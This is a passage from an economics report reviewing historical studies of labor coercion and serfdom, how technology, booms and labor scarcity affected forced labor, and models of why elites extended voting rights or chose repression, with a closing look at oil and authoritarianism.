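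A boom raises both a worker's value to his employer and the offers he gets elsewhere, and the British results suggest that the first effect was stronger. But employers could prosecute only workers who broke their contracts, so if more people quit during a boom, prosecutions would rise even if employers were no stricter. The wage increases after 1875 are better evidence that the law had held pay down.

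Workers may have received steadier pay in return. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that employers could offer it in bad years because workers could not leave in good ones. Wages were lower on average but varied less. This makes the law a milder case than slavery, although a worker who accepted an unexpectedly good offer still faced prison.

In Puerto Rico, the government forced unskilled laborers to work for landowners from 1849 to 1874. *Labor coercion and the accumulation of human capital* (Bobonis and Morrow, 2014) compares places with land more and less suitable for coffee as the world price changed. In a free labor market, a coffee boom should raise the pay for picking coffee and tempt some children to leave school early. Higher coffee prices had no effect on literacy in coffee-growing areas during the forced labor period, but reduced it after forced labor was abolished.

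Landowners probably kept the gains from the boom while they could force people to work, so young people had no better reason than before to leave school. The study is therefore indirect evidence about who received the gains, but it does not establish that landowners used more force when coffee prices rose. Schooling is also not a simple measure of freedom, because fewer people here learned to read when unskilled work paid better.

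Employers can also use debt to hold workers during a boom. When American demand for twine rose in the late nineteenth century, estate owners in Yucatán, Mexico, lent their workers more money, according to *Coercion, Culture and Debt Contracts*. The loans both attracted workers and bound them. A worker might welcome the money and discover only later that he could not leave until he repaid it.

### Planters' power after slavery in the British West Indies

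When slavery ended in the British West Indies in 1838, planters could no longer legally force people to work, but on some islands they still controlled the land and the courts. The economists Dippel, Greif and Trefler compared 14 of the colonies from 1838 to 1914 to find out how much this control lowered wages (*Labour coercion and outside options*, VoxEU).

The comparison relies on the difference in terrain between Barbados and neighboring St Vincent. Barbados is low and flat, and plantations owned more than 95 percent of it just before emancipation. On St Vincent, cane grew well only near the coast, and 70 percent of the land was still public. The public land had made little difference to enslaved people, because the island was too small for runaways to hide in the hills. After emancipation, freed people could settle on it and grow food, cocoa and other crops.

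Freed people on Barbados had only small garden plots that belonged to the planters. If they refused to work on the plantation, the planter evicted them, and constables arrested anyone who stayed as a squatter. Colonial laws also prevented freed people from moving to other islands. Planters and the police left these legally free workers with almost nothing to live on except plantation work.

Dippel, Greif and Trefler found that when the plantations' economic power fell by half, farm wages rose by 60 percent. This is surprising because plantations were the main employers of wage labor, so their decline should have reduced the demand for workers. Imprisonment and prosecutions for squatting and trespassing fell at the same time. The economists attribute about three-quarters of the effect on wages to this reduction in coercion.

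That share is less certain than the increase in wages. Court cases and imprisonment are imperfect measures of coercion, since a threat of eviction may be enough to make someone work. The hills also gave people farmland, which would have raised wages even if the courts had treated planters and workers equally. With only 14 colonies, it is hard to separate the effect of the land from that of the planters' loss of power.

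### Why the Black Death had opposite effects

A labor shortage also makes each worker more valuable, but it can raise what other employers will pay. The best-known shortage followed the Black Death, the plague that spread across Europe from 1346 to 1353. Serfdom declined in most of western Europe over the next century and a half, but in most of central and eastern Europe it survived and later became harsher, in what historians call the second serfdom.

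*Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) reviews the long argument over this difference. The historian Michael Postan thought serfdom weakened in England because peasants could move to vacant farms or to workshops in towns. In his view, population growth in the two centuries before the plague had strengthened serfdom by taking such options away. The historian Robert Brenner objected that similar labor shortages had preceded opposite outcomes in east and west, so he attributed the difference to the struggle between lords and peasants.

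Acemoglu and Wolitzky's answer is that eastern towns were too weak to offer peasants much of an alternative, and town populations fit this. In 1750, about 7 percent of people in countries with serfdom lived in towns of more than 5,000 inhabitants, compared with 17 to 19 percent elsewhere, according to *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2018). But these figures date from four centuries after the plague, and serfdom itself may have kept the towns small by stopping people from moving there.

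Grain exports are another common explanation. Western cities bought large amounts of grain from the Baltic, which made farm labor there more valuable, as cotton did in Egypt. Marian Małowist, a historian of this trade, argued that grain exports tightened serfdom in the east. He also thought eastern lords had made concessions to peasants in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries because people were scarce. If both claims are right, scarce labor helped peasants until lords had a profitable export and enough power to keep peasants from leaving.

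Exports cannot explain every case. Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, has no coast, and many of its lords made money from breweries, fish farms, glassworks and ironworks. The history of its laws seems at least as important. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021), a later version of the Bohemian study, describes how the nobility won a war in 1435 and then obtained laws that let lords demand more labor and restrict movement. Many lords expanded their own farms and workshops only after 1550, when these laws were already in place.

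### Bohemian villages in 1757

Differences in laws and politics make it hard to compare whole countries, so Klein and Ogilvie compared villages within Bohemia, where the same laws applied. A tax register from 1757 records how much labor each village owed its lord. On average, each of the 11,349 villages in their study had 13.5 households and owed 27 days of work a week, or about two days per household. About 16 percent of the villages owed no labor, although their residents still needed permission to move.

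Villages with more land per household owed more labor. In the three-quarters of villages with less than 12 hectares per household, 10 percent more land went with roughly 2 to 3.4 percent more days of work. Including the work of oxen and horses raises the increase to between 5 and 10 percent in most villages. Klein and Ogilvie suggest that lords particularly valued animals for hauling grain, wood and ore, and that serfs had trouble hiding a team of oxen from the lord.

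The effect faded where labor was extremely scarce. In villages with more than about 30 hectares per household, additional land was no longer associated with additional forced labor. Klein and Ogilvie think families there needed nearly all their labor to feed themselves. After the Thirty Years War, some lords temporarily excused badly depopulated villages from labor duties, apparently for this reason.

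Nearby towns did not protect serfs. Most towns belonged to lords, and their residents were serfs of a kind too. Town craftsmen also tried to keep villagers from competing with them. In the few cases where Klein and Ogilvie found an effect, villages with better access to towns owed the lord slightly more labor, perhaps because he could sell more there. A town therefore improves workers' outside options only if they can enter it and work there.

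Klein and Ogilvie conclude that Domar was right about the effect of scarce labor within a serf society. But the labor serfs owed their lords was partly rent for land, and people with larger farms usually pay more rent even in a free market. A household with 10 percent more land owed only about 3 percent more human labor, so it owed less per hectare. This is compatible with lords working serfs harder where labor was scarce, but also with rent that rose slowly with farm size.

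The later version of the study is more cautious about the theory. A single village with few workers hardly changes the price of grain or wages in a distant town, so comparing villages cannot test most of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's market model. Klein and colleagues instead describe a lord who chooses between forced and hired labor. When workers have more land of their own, they demand higher pay for hired work and try harder to avoid forced work, so either kind can become relatively more expensive.

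### Plague and labor dues in Estonia

*Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) avoids the rent problem by counting days of forced labor per unit of land. Estonian lords recorded every serf household's duties in written contracts, which they revised about every 15 years. The contracts measured land in haken, each equal to about six hectares of suitable land. In 1732 the average manor demanded 27.5 days of work a week per haken. A household with a quarter of a haken therefore owed almost seven days a week, which it could meet only by sending more than one person or hiring someone.

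Three plagues struck Estonia in the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. The worst, from 1710 to 1712, killed an estimated 57 percent of the population, but deaths varied greatly over short distances, from nobody on some manors to every serf on others. Raster found that, within a county, roads, soil, farm animals and population density did not predict which manors would have the most deaths. Before the plague, manors with high and low mortality had also followed similar trends in the amount of land they farmed, so comparing them is close to an experiment.

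By 1732, a manor with half its earlier population demanded about 4.3 more days of labor a week per haken than one whose population had not changed. When Raster uses recorded deaths to isolate the population change caused by the plague, the estimate rises to 9.4 days. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from half a day to 18 days, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that survivors could bargain for lighter duties.

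The results for the plagues of 1605–1606 and 1657 are weaker, and the effects are much smaller. Without death counts for these plagues, Raster uses changes in each manor's population. Populations rose on average between the contracts he compares, so the estimates depend largely on which manors recovered fastest.

Estonian serfs had few ways to benefit from being scarce. Their lords were mostly German-speaking nobles who acted as local judges, controlled access to towns and helped each other recover runaways. Raster reports that the plague increased forced labor more where serfs had fewer outside options and where lords faced less competition for workers. One sign of weak competition was a single noble family owning several neighboring manors.

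The nobles abolished serfdom in 1816–1819 but kept labor duties legal for several more decades. Peasants could now move if they registered with the police. Those who moved went to manors that demanded, on average, 2.3 fewer days of labor a week per haken than the manors they left. Their choices suggest that the ban on movement had protected harsh lords from losing workers to milder ones.

### A ban on movement in Denmark

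The Danish law of 1733 allows a more direct test of such a ban because the law itself changed. *Monopsony Power and Wages* finds a drop in farmhands' wages, which also appears in a comparison with Scania, a nearby Swedish province where the Danish law did not apply. A general change in Danish wages is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

The law may also have kept boys from rural families out of apprenticeships in towns, although the evidence is only suggestive. That would have reduced their outside options for life, not just for the years they worked on a particular estate. *The effect of serfdom on labor markets*, an early draft by Jensen, Radu and colleagues, notes that revisionist historians doubted the law's importance because workers found ways around it. Some probably did, but the drop in wages suggests that many could not.

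### Why the same shock can help or hurt workers

When forced work became more valuable, owners generally used more force if workers had trouble leaving and the government helped to hold them. Soldiers provided this help in Egypt, and magistrates did in Britain. The Bohemian crown banned lords from luring away each other's serfs with lighter duties. Without such help, an owner who treats his workers badly can lose them to a competitor just when they are most valuable.

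Workers gained in some of these cases but not in others. Free laborers in Egypt earned higher wages during the boom even as slavery grew, and many western European peasants gained from the labor shortage after the Black Death, but Estonian serfs had to work more. Nearly all Estonian peasants were serfs, so there was no large group of free workers whose wages could rise. In an economy with both free and coerced labor, a boom can therefore make free workers better off while making other people more likely targets for slave traders.

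The effect sizes cannot be compared directly, because the measures range from slaves in a census to prosecutions and labor contracts. The studies are good evidence that owners respond to higher returns. But almost all of them cover places where forced labor was already legal, so they are weak evidence that a boom or a shortage would lead a society of free workers to introduce slavery or serfdom. The Danish study shows what happened after a government restricted movement but does not test why the government did so.

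A labor-saving machine can raise the value of the workers who remain, as high cotton prices did in Egypt. It can also reduce the number of workers an owner needs, which makes labor less scarce, the opposite of a plague's effect. If scarcity led Estonian lords to demand more work, a machine that relieved it might have led them to demand less. But the machine could also have made their estates more profitable and given them a reason to expand, which might soon have left them short of workers again.

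## Cases in which technology weakened coercion

In nineteenth-century Prussia and the twentieth-century American South, machinery gave landowners reasons to release workers they had long held by force. Prussian lords who owned factories wanted workers who would be careful. Southern planters who bought mechanical cotton pickers no longer wanted many field workers.

### Prussian lords who wanted willing workers

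Prussia abolished serfdom in law in 1807, soon after Napoleon defeated it. Peasants were personally free by 1810, but most still owed their lord labor for life unless they paid to end the obligation. For the largest group, an ordinance of 1821 set the price at 25 times the yearly value of their labor and other dues, payable in money or land. Lords and peasants negotiated under state supervision, and local officials tended to side with the nobility. Some lords settled quickly, while others refused to settle for decades.

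Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024) argue in *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* that lords with more industrial capital freed their serfs sooner because they had more to gain from skilled, willing workers. A lord can take all the extra money a serf makes by learning to fire a kiln well, so the serf has little reason to learn. Fenoaltea argued that fear is a poor way to get careful work, so punishing the serf may not help. A free worker has more reason to learn because he can keep part of what his skill earns.

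In their model, output Y depends on physical capital K and on effective labor H, which grows as workers put in more care and skill:

Y = A K^α H^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, and α is the share of output that goes to capital owners when labor is free. Capital and effective labor each make the other more productive. A lord with serfs keeps all output above their subsistence, but they supply only a minimum of effective labor. A lord with free workers must pay them the market wage, so he keeps a smaller share of a larger output.

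For example, suppose A is 1, α is one half and a serf's subsistence costs 1. A serf supplies one unit of effective labor. A free worker who exerts effort e supplies (1 + e)^0.8 units, and the effort costs him e.

| Capital per worker | Output of a serf | Output of a free worker | Lord's income from a serf | Lord's income from a free worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.00 | 5.47 | 3.00 | 2.74 |
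| 25 | 5.00 | 7.94 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| 36 | 6.00 | 10.76 | 5.00 | 5.38 |

With 16 units of capital per worker, the lord frees a serf only for a payment of at least 0.26. With 25 units he would accept 0.03, and with 36 he would free the serf for nothing. The model therefore predicts that lords with more capital free their serfs faster and charge them less.

Johann Gottlob Nathusius, a tobacco manufacturer from Magdeburg, fits the prediction. He bought three estates in 1810 and 1811 and added a porcelain factory, a machine factory and a sugar refinery. His daughter wrote that the peasants served him at first, but that he soon insisted on a cheap settlement for them.

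The model leaves out the possibility of rewarding serfs without freeing them. In Silesia, many serfs spun and wove linen at home for piece wages. The economist Lujo Brentano wrote in 1893 that free weavers there made the high-quality cloth and serfs the mass product. Piece wages may therefore have worked less well than freedom, but they worked well enough for lords to run a large industry with serfs.

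### Settlements in 261 counties

Ashraf and colleagues tested both predictions with official records from 261 Prussian counties. They divided the number of settlements under the 1821 ordinance up to 1848 by the rural population, leaving out people on small holdings who did not yet qualify. The result averaged 6 percent and ranged from zero to 52 percent. Nobody had counted the serfs in each county, so this is only a rough measure of how many gained their freedom.

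The study uses the number of water mills per 1,000 people in 1819 to measure lords' capital. Nobles owned nearly all the mills and could oblige peasants to use them, as English lords had done. Grain mills did not need many skilled workers, but the study treats them as a sign of industrial wealth, and counties with more mills in 1819 did have more factories in 1849.

A county with one standard deviation more mills had an emancipation rate about 0.24 standard deviations higher. Adjusting for dozens of other differences, including towns, railways, uprisings and Napoleonic occupation, lowered the figure only to 0.21. Mills account for about 6 percent of the variation in emancipation rates between counties, and urbanization, a proxy for serfs' outside options, accounts for about 5 percent.

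Peasants also paid less for their freedom in counties with more mills, which suggests that lords there were more willing to let them go. If serfs near growing industries had bought their freedom faster simply to take better jobs, their eagerness should have pushed the price up. However, the payment records are not entirely reliable, and one historian suspects that the 1848 figures understate what peasants paid.

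The evidence is weakest when counties are compared within the same province. There the link between mills and the rate of emancipation falls to 0.08 and is no longer statistically significant, although the link with lower payments remains. Ashraf and colleagues argue that mills are a noisy measure and that the comparison discards over a fifth of the variation in them. They also divided the map into made-up regions 1,000 times, and the link usually lost significance there as well. This suggests that the loss of significance is not due to anything particular to the real provinces, but also that most of the evidence comes from differences between large regions, which may have differed in ways the study does not measure.

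The terms of freedom were often poor. An 1811 edict had made peasants with weaker land rights give up between a third and two-thirds of their land, and many freed peasants had too little left to live on and kept working for the same estates as wage laborers. Until 1842 they needed a permit to settle in another municipality, and after that they still had to pay a large fee. Lords could therefore free their serfs and still expect to keep most of them as workers. This is hard to reconcile with the model, in which employers compete for free workers and pay them accordingly. If workers could not leave, a lord might have taken much of the gain from their skills even after freeing them.

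By 1849, counties with faster emancipation had a larger share of working-age men in skilled manufacturing jobs. The share was 1.8 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of emancipation, or 1.1 points after adjusting for mills. Some of these men may have learned their trades before buying their freedom.

Lords could negotiate these settlements only after military defeat led the Prussian government to abolish serfdom. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that industrial capital affected how quickly lords gave up forced labor once the law had changed, but much weaker evidence that capital would have led them to change the law.

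### Holding workers on Southern plantations

After the American Civil War, many freed people in the cotton South became sharecroppers, tenants who paid their rent with part of the crop. Southern states made it illegal for one planter to hire away another's workers and for people without a home to be out of work. Historians disagree about how well these laws kept Black workers from moving, but planters clearly tried hard to keep them.

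One of the planters' methods was to offer protection. In *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (1993), the economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie describe an unwritten contract in which workers gave faithful service in return for things that money could not easily buy. Their book *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999) lists medical care, housing, credit, help in old age and intercession with the law. The most valuable benefit was protection from violence, which Black workers needed because they had few civil rights. The arrangement saved planters money because loyal workers needed less supervision and were less likely to quit.

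In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, violence by other white people lowered a worker's outside option, so the planter could pay less. According to the Independent Institute's review of the book, the class that supplied the protectors also promoted the hostile laws and customs.

In *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* (1985), Alston and Ferrie argue that Southern legislators resisted government pensions and unemployment benefits in the 1930s to keep farm labor cheap and dependent on planters.

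### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, and local planters took control of many of them. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu 2013) describes how guards forced Black refugees to work on the levees or on planters' farms and beat those who tried to leave. In one camp, Black people had to work without pay and wear labor tags to get food. Planters could apply to have "their" workers returned. One of the country's largest cotton companies moved its workers to its own camp by special train.

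Many Black families left anyway. The abuse had destroyed planters' reputation as protectors, and families the flood had already driven from home had less to lose by leaving. The Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, reported the abuses and listed jobs in Northern cities.

Hornbeck and Naidu used census data for 163 counties from 1900 to 1970 to compare flooded counties with similar nearby counties that had stayed dry. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it stayed lower for decades. The value of farm machinery in flooded counties had recovered by 1930 and then grew faster than elsewhere. By 1940 it was 46 to 81 percent higher than it would have been without the flood, depending on which other differences between counties the estimate adjusts for.

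The gap in machinery between flooded and unflooded counties widened over time. If farmers in flooded counties had only been replacing ruined equipment with newer models, the gap should have appeared at once and closed later. Counties near other large Southern rivers showed no similar change over the same years, which makes it less likely that the change was already under way in river counties generally.

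Planters bought machines because they had lost cheap Black labor, and they seem to have been right that this labor was worth money to them. If losing it had pushed them into a more profitable way of farming, land values should have jumped soon after the flood, but they did not.

Hornbeck and Naidu's model gives a simple formula for what a planter has to pay a Black worker:

local wage = Northern wage − value of protection − cost of moving

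A planter can keep a worker for $5 a week if a Northern job pays $10, the planter's protection is worth $2 to the worker, and moving costs the worker the equivalent of $3. If a flood halves both the value of the protection and the cost of moving, the planter has to pay $7.50. A machine that does the same work for $6 a week is then worth buying, though it wasn't before the flood.

### Departure first, then machines

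In the 1930s planters could already buy tractors for plowing and planting, but they still needed people to pick the cotton. International Harvester, a farm equipment maker, began commercial production of a mechanical picker only in April 1948. Many workers had already left by then, so the first departures cannot have been a response to the picker. The South's rural Black population fell by 21 percent between 1940 and 1950, according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*. *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005) reports that pay for picking cotton, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled during the Second World War, and that picking by machine did not become cheaper than picking by hand in the South until the late 1950s.

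*The Second Great Emancipation* (Holley 2000) concludes that workers left the Delta for better opportunities and that the mechanical cotton picker allowed cotton growing to continue without them. It estimates that higher industrial pay explains 60 percent of the decline in picking jobs and machines 40 percent. An earlier study by Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 percent to industrial pay and 21 percent to machines.

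Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, point out a problem with both estimates. If factories had been drawing workers away faster than growers stopped needing them, picking wages should have risen. But they fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964, after adjusting for inflation, so growers' demand for pickers must have been shrinking faster than the supply.

Their later study of the South attributes 41 percent of the decline in hand-picked cotton over those years to cheaper machine picking, 24 percent to falling cotton prices and about 11 percent to higher wages elsewhere. A federal program that paid growers to take land out of cotton also reduced demand for pickers by about 16 percent in the four years it operated.

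Holley is probably right that workers' departures in the 1940s made growers want machines, and Grove and Heinicke are probably right that cheaper machines displaced many of the remaining workers in the years that followed. The decline in hand picking was distinct from migration, however. In another study, Heinicke attributes at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the mechanical picker alone.

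### What happened to people planters no longer needed

Alston and Ferrie argue that planters lost their reason to offer paternalism once machines picked the cotton. Southern politicians then stopped blocking federal welfare programs that could replace it. The timing is consistent with this argument, but also with other explanations. The civil rights movement was growing, and migration had turned racial inequality from a Southern matter into a national one. Machines may have weakened one source of opposition without being the main reason the laws changed.

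Planters who no longer needed forced labor could still want obedience. In *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe*, Jerome (2020) studied the Delta Council, through which Mississippi planters promoted mechanization after migration had raised their labor costs. The planters also tried to preserve racial segregation.

Displaced workers got little help. The federal government subsidized and coordinated the mechanization of cotton, but proposals to retrain farm workers or help them relocate failed, as Grove and Heinicke note. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked in the fields, remembered the arrival of the mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". Some displaced people moved to nearby small towns or stayed where they were, which may partly explain the lasting pockets of poverty in the South.

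Migrants generally earned more in the North, although they faced growing segregation in its cities. Their arrival lowered the wages of Black workers already living there, as Chapel notes in a paper on the migration's effects.

Northern jobs were essential to the better outcomes. Suppose the Northern job in the earlier example pays only $7 a week. The planter can then pay $2 before the flood and $4.50 after it. A worker is cheaper than the $6 machine in both cases, so the flood would not lead him to mechanize. If the price of the machine later falls to $1, he will replace his workers whether or not they can find work elsewhere.

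Something like this may have happened during the Depression of the 1930s, when Northern jobs were scarce. Hornbeck and Naidu cite research suggesting that federal farm programs displaced tenants from their plots. Planters could then hire them cheaply for just the harvest and use tractors for more of the other work.

Prussia is a partial exception, since lords there freed serfs who had few other places to work. But unlike planters with mechanical pickers, the lords still needed these people's labor, so they stood to gain from treating them as free workers.

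### Replacing workers, needing skill and raising the value of force

| Effect of the technology | Example | What owners had reason to do | Result for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes unskilled forced work more valuable | Cotton gin | Hold more people | More slavery and forced migration |
| Needs care and skill | Prussian factories | Let workers keep some of what they earn | Legal freedom, often with little land |
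| Replaces forced work | Cotton picker | Let workers go | Migration to better jobs, or poverty at home |

A technology that needs skilled workers gives an owner a reason to free or hire them, but it may also give him a reason to force more people to supply them with raw materials. At an ironworks on a noble estate at Wocklum, in Westphalia, experienced charcoal burners earned high wages while serfs hauled wood and ore. Potosí had a similar division on a much larger scale, between hired refinery workers and drafted miners.

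The skill argument also applies to farming. Ashraf and colleagues cite Fenoaltea's comparison of ancient Mediterranean olive groves and vineyards, where slavery disappeared, with American cotton and sugar plantations, where it remained viable. Olive trees and vines needed more careful tending than cotton and sugar cane. A crop or machine that requires less care would reduce the advantage of free labor.

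To weaken coercion, a technology must also replace enough of the forced work. Using tractors instead of mules cut the labor needed to grow cotton by about 30 percent, but planters still needed whole families at harvest time. That gave them a reason to keep those families on yearly contracts, which reduced the money a tractor saved. The mechanical picker replaced most harvest workers, so planters no longer had to hold families all year to secure their labor in the fall.

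## Statistical studies of rulers who need their subjects less

A planter who bought a mechanical cotton picker could let his workers leave. A ruler who no longer needs his subjects' work cannot get rid of them so easily, and they can still revolt. Rulers therefore have two kinds of reason to grant rights. They may need something from people, such as taxes, military service or skilled work, and get more of it by giving them a say in government. They may also fear what people will do if they are denied rights. A new technology or source of income can remove one reason and leave the other, as when oil revenue reduces a king's need to tax his subjects but not their ability to revolt.

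Researchers have tested these ideas with data on voting rights, oil, armies and irrigation. Most of the studies measure how democratic a country is. This is only a rough guide to coercion, because elected governments coerce people too and some dictatorships rarely need to use open force.

### Why elites extended the vote

Before 1832, less than 10 percent of British adults could vote, nearly all of them rich or aristocratic. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. The elite could have guessed that poorer voters would raise its taxes, so its decision to let them vote needs explaining.

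Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots had broken out repeatedly in the years before that reform, and they broke out again in London's Hyde Park before the reform of 1867.

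In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that fears revolution gives people the vote instead of money because they would not trust a promise to share its income. The poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, for example after a lost war or during a depression. Once the danger has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and people who expect this would rather revolt while they can. In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) describe the vote as turning the power a group has through force, which may not last, into power that political institutions give it, which is harder to take back.

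A little algebra shows how much a promise is worth. Suppose the poor earn x a year and would vote themselves a yearly transfer of T if they could. A threat of revolution arises in any year with probability q, and the elite pays T only in those years. If people value next year's income at β times this year's, a promise made during a threat is worth as much to them as a steady yearly income of

x + T[1 − β(1 − q)].

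The vote is worth x + T. With β at 0.9, the promise is worth only 19 percent of the transfer if threats arise one year in ten, but 82 percent if they arise eight years in ten. An elite that faces constant threats can prevent revolt with transfers and stay in power, because people expect the payments to continue. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

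The model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. France fits this assumption poorly, since it introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850 and had a coup the following year. The model also treats the poor as a single player, so it leaves out the difficulty of organizing a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed to reform, especially to votes for women. In 2018 they posted *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. The example below uses a simpler model from their 2006 book.

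### When repression costs less than the vote

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson let rulers choose between promising transfers, extending the vote and using force. If, for example, ten rulers earn 55 each and 90 citizens earn 5 each, a revolution that destroyed half of all income and gave the rest to the citizens would leave each citizen with 5.56. The citizens would gain by revolting, so the rulers have to respond.

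If the citizens could vote, they would tax everyone's income and share the proceeds equally. In this example, a tax at rate t wastes t²/2 of total income, so the best rate for them is 50 percent. The tax collects an average of 5 per person, wastes 1.25 and returns 3.75 to each person, which leaves each citizen with 6.25. The rulers could promise the same tax without giving up power. But if citizens think there is only a 30 percent chance that the rulers will keep the promise, it is worth 5.38 to them, and they revolt.

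Repression always succeeds in this version of the model, but it costs everyone a share of their income.

| Rulers' choice | Income of each ruler | Income of each citizen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise a 50 percent tax | 0 | 5.56 | Revolution |
| Extend the vote | 31.25 | 6.25 | Democracy |
| Repress at a cost of 50 percent | 27.50 | 2.50 | Rulers keep power |
| Repress at a cost of 20 percent | 44.00 | 4.00 | Rulers keep power |

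The rulers do better by repressing if repression costs less than about 43 percent of everyone's income, and by extending the vote if it costs more. If a new technology cut the cost from 50 to 20 percent, the citizens would lose the vote and more than a third of the income they would have had in a democracy, even though they would be just as numerous, productive and angry as before.

Rulers find repression less attractive when citizens believe their promises. If citizens thought there was a 60 percent chance that the rulers would keep their word, a promised tax of about 25 percent would be enough to prevent a revolution. The rulers could then expect to keep about 48 each, and would use force only if it cost less than about 12 percent of income.

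Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to emerge mostly at intermediate levels of inequality. If rulers earned 64 each and citizens 4, giving citizens the vote would leave each ruler with 29.80, while repression at a cost of 50 percent would leave him with 32. The rulers would repress because greater inequality makes democracy more costly to them. In a much more equal society, where citizens already earned 5.56 or more, nobody would gain from a revolution, so the rulers could stay in power without repressing or conceding anything. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this helps explain both the lack of pressure for democracy in Singapore and the long use of repression in Central America and South Africa.

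The example leaves out the people who carry out repression. A ruler who depends on soldiers has to pay them and risks their changing sides. In December 1989 the Romanian government ordered its army to stop the protests, but the army sided with the demonstrators. The example also leaves out the threat of a strike, because the rulers' income of 55 does not depend on whether citizens go to work.

### Foreign revolutions and votes at home

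Domestic riots and strikes are poor evidence that fear caused reform, because the same economic or political trouble could produce both unrest and reform. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) instead examines revolutions in other countries. Danish politics did not cause the French and German revolutions of 1848, but news of them reached Copenhagen, and the king soon accepted a constitution and a wider franchise.

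Aidt and Jensen studied 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the share of people of voting age who had the right to vote, leaving out women where only men could vote. They compared changes in this share with the number of revolutionary events abroad, after adjusting for income, education, urbanization, war and lasting differences between countries. They counted an event as revolutionary if at least two armed groups with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state for a month or more.

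One more revolutionary event in Europe raised the share of people who could vote by just under two percentage points in the average country. In a separate analysis of the timing of reforms, one more event roughly doubled the odds that a country would pass a major reform that year. Income, education and urbanization had little effect, contrary to the common view that countries become democratic as they modernize.

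Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of about 33 percentage points, which is what their equation predicts if there were one more revolution every year indefinitely. The effect builds up because voting rights change slowly, so the equation carries most of each year's level over to the next. After a single revolution, the predicted effect starts at about two points and fades.

The data cover 12 countries over more than a century, but they contain few independent cases because many of the reforms came during two waves of revolution, in 1848–1850 and 1918–1919. In the second wave, the effects of the Russian Revolution are hard to separate from those of the First World War. Nearby revolutions had larger effects than distant ones, which suggests that a general change of mood across Europe does not explain everything. But neighboring countries also share newspapers and political ideas,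 so some rulers may have reformed because they were persuaded rather than because they feared revolution.

The published version, *Workers of the world, unite!* (2014), describes the evidence as "consistent with" the theory, which seems about right. The study supports the claim that elites extended the vote when they feared revolution, but it gives little evidence on what happens when repression becomes cheaper. In the earlier version, countries that spent more of their budgets on police, defense, administration and courts extended the vote less, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Budget share is also a poor measure of the cost of repression, because a government with cheap, effective police might spend little on them.

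### Oil and taxpayers

A ruler with oil comes closer to not needing people, because a few thousand workers, many of them foreigners, can produce most of the government's income. Writers who warn of an "intelligence curse" from AI borrow the idea from research on oil.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with larger oil exports were more authoritarian, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He tested three explanations. A government with oil income can keep taxes low and hand out favors, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for stronger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without the social changes that usually accompany economic growth and may lead people to demand democracy. In this report's terms, oil reduces a ruler's need for taxpayers and perhaps for skilled workers.

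The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in 2011. Countries with a lot of oil may differ from others in ways that made them authoritarian before they produced any. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked 163 countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no sign that a country became less democratic as its oil income grew. They also looked separately at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. More resource income went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

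In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced oil worth $100 per person until Mexico did in 1918, so the first century of the data provides almost no evidence about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

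Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. If the threshold for counting as an oil producer is raised from $100 to $500 per person a year, they did so five times as often.

Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in the 53-country comparison. Many oil countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further in the same direction. A study of oil countries alone can't detect this difference.

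The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Andersen and Ross used a democracy scale from 0 to 100, with an average score of about 46. If they assume that oil's effect changed in 1980, an increase of about $2,600 in yearly oil income per person lowers a country's score by one point over five years. If they assume 1984 instead, the same increase lowers it by 4.7 points. The estimate is unreliable because moving the date by four years makes it almost five times as large. They chose these dates knowing the history, and they say they cannot prove that nationalization was the cause because the data on it are too poor.

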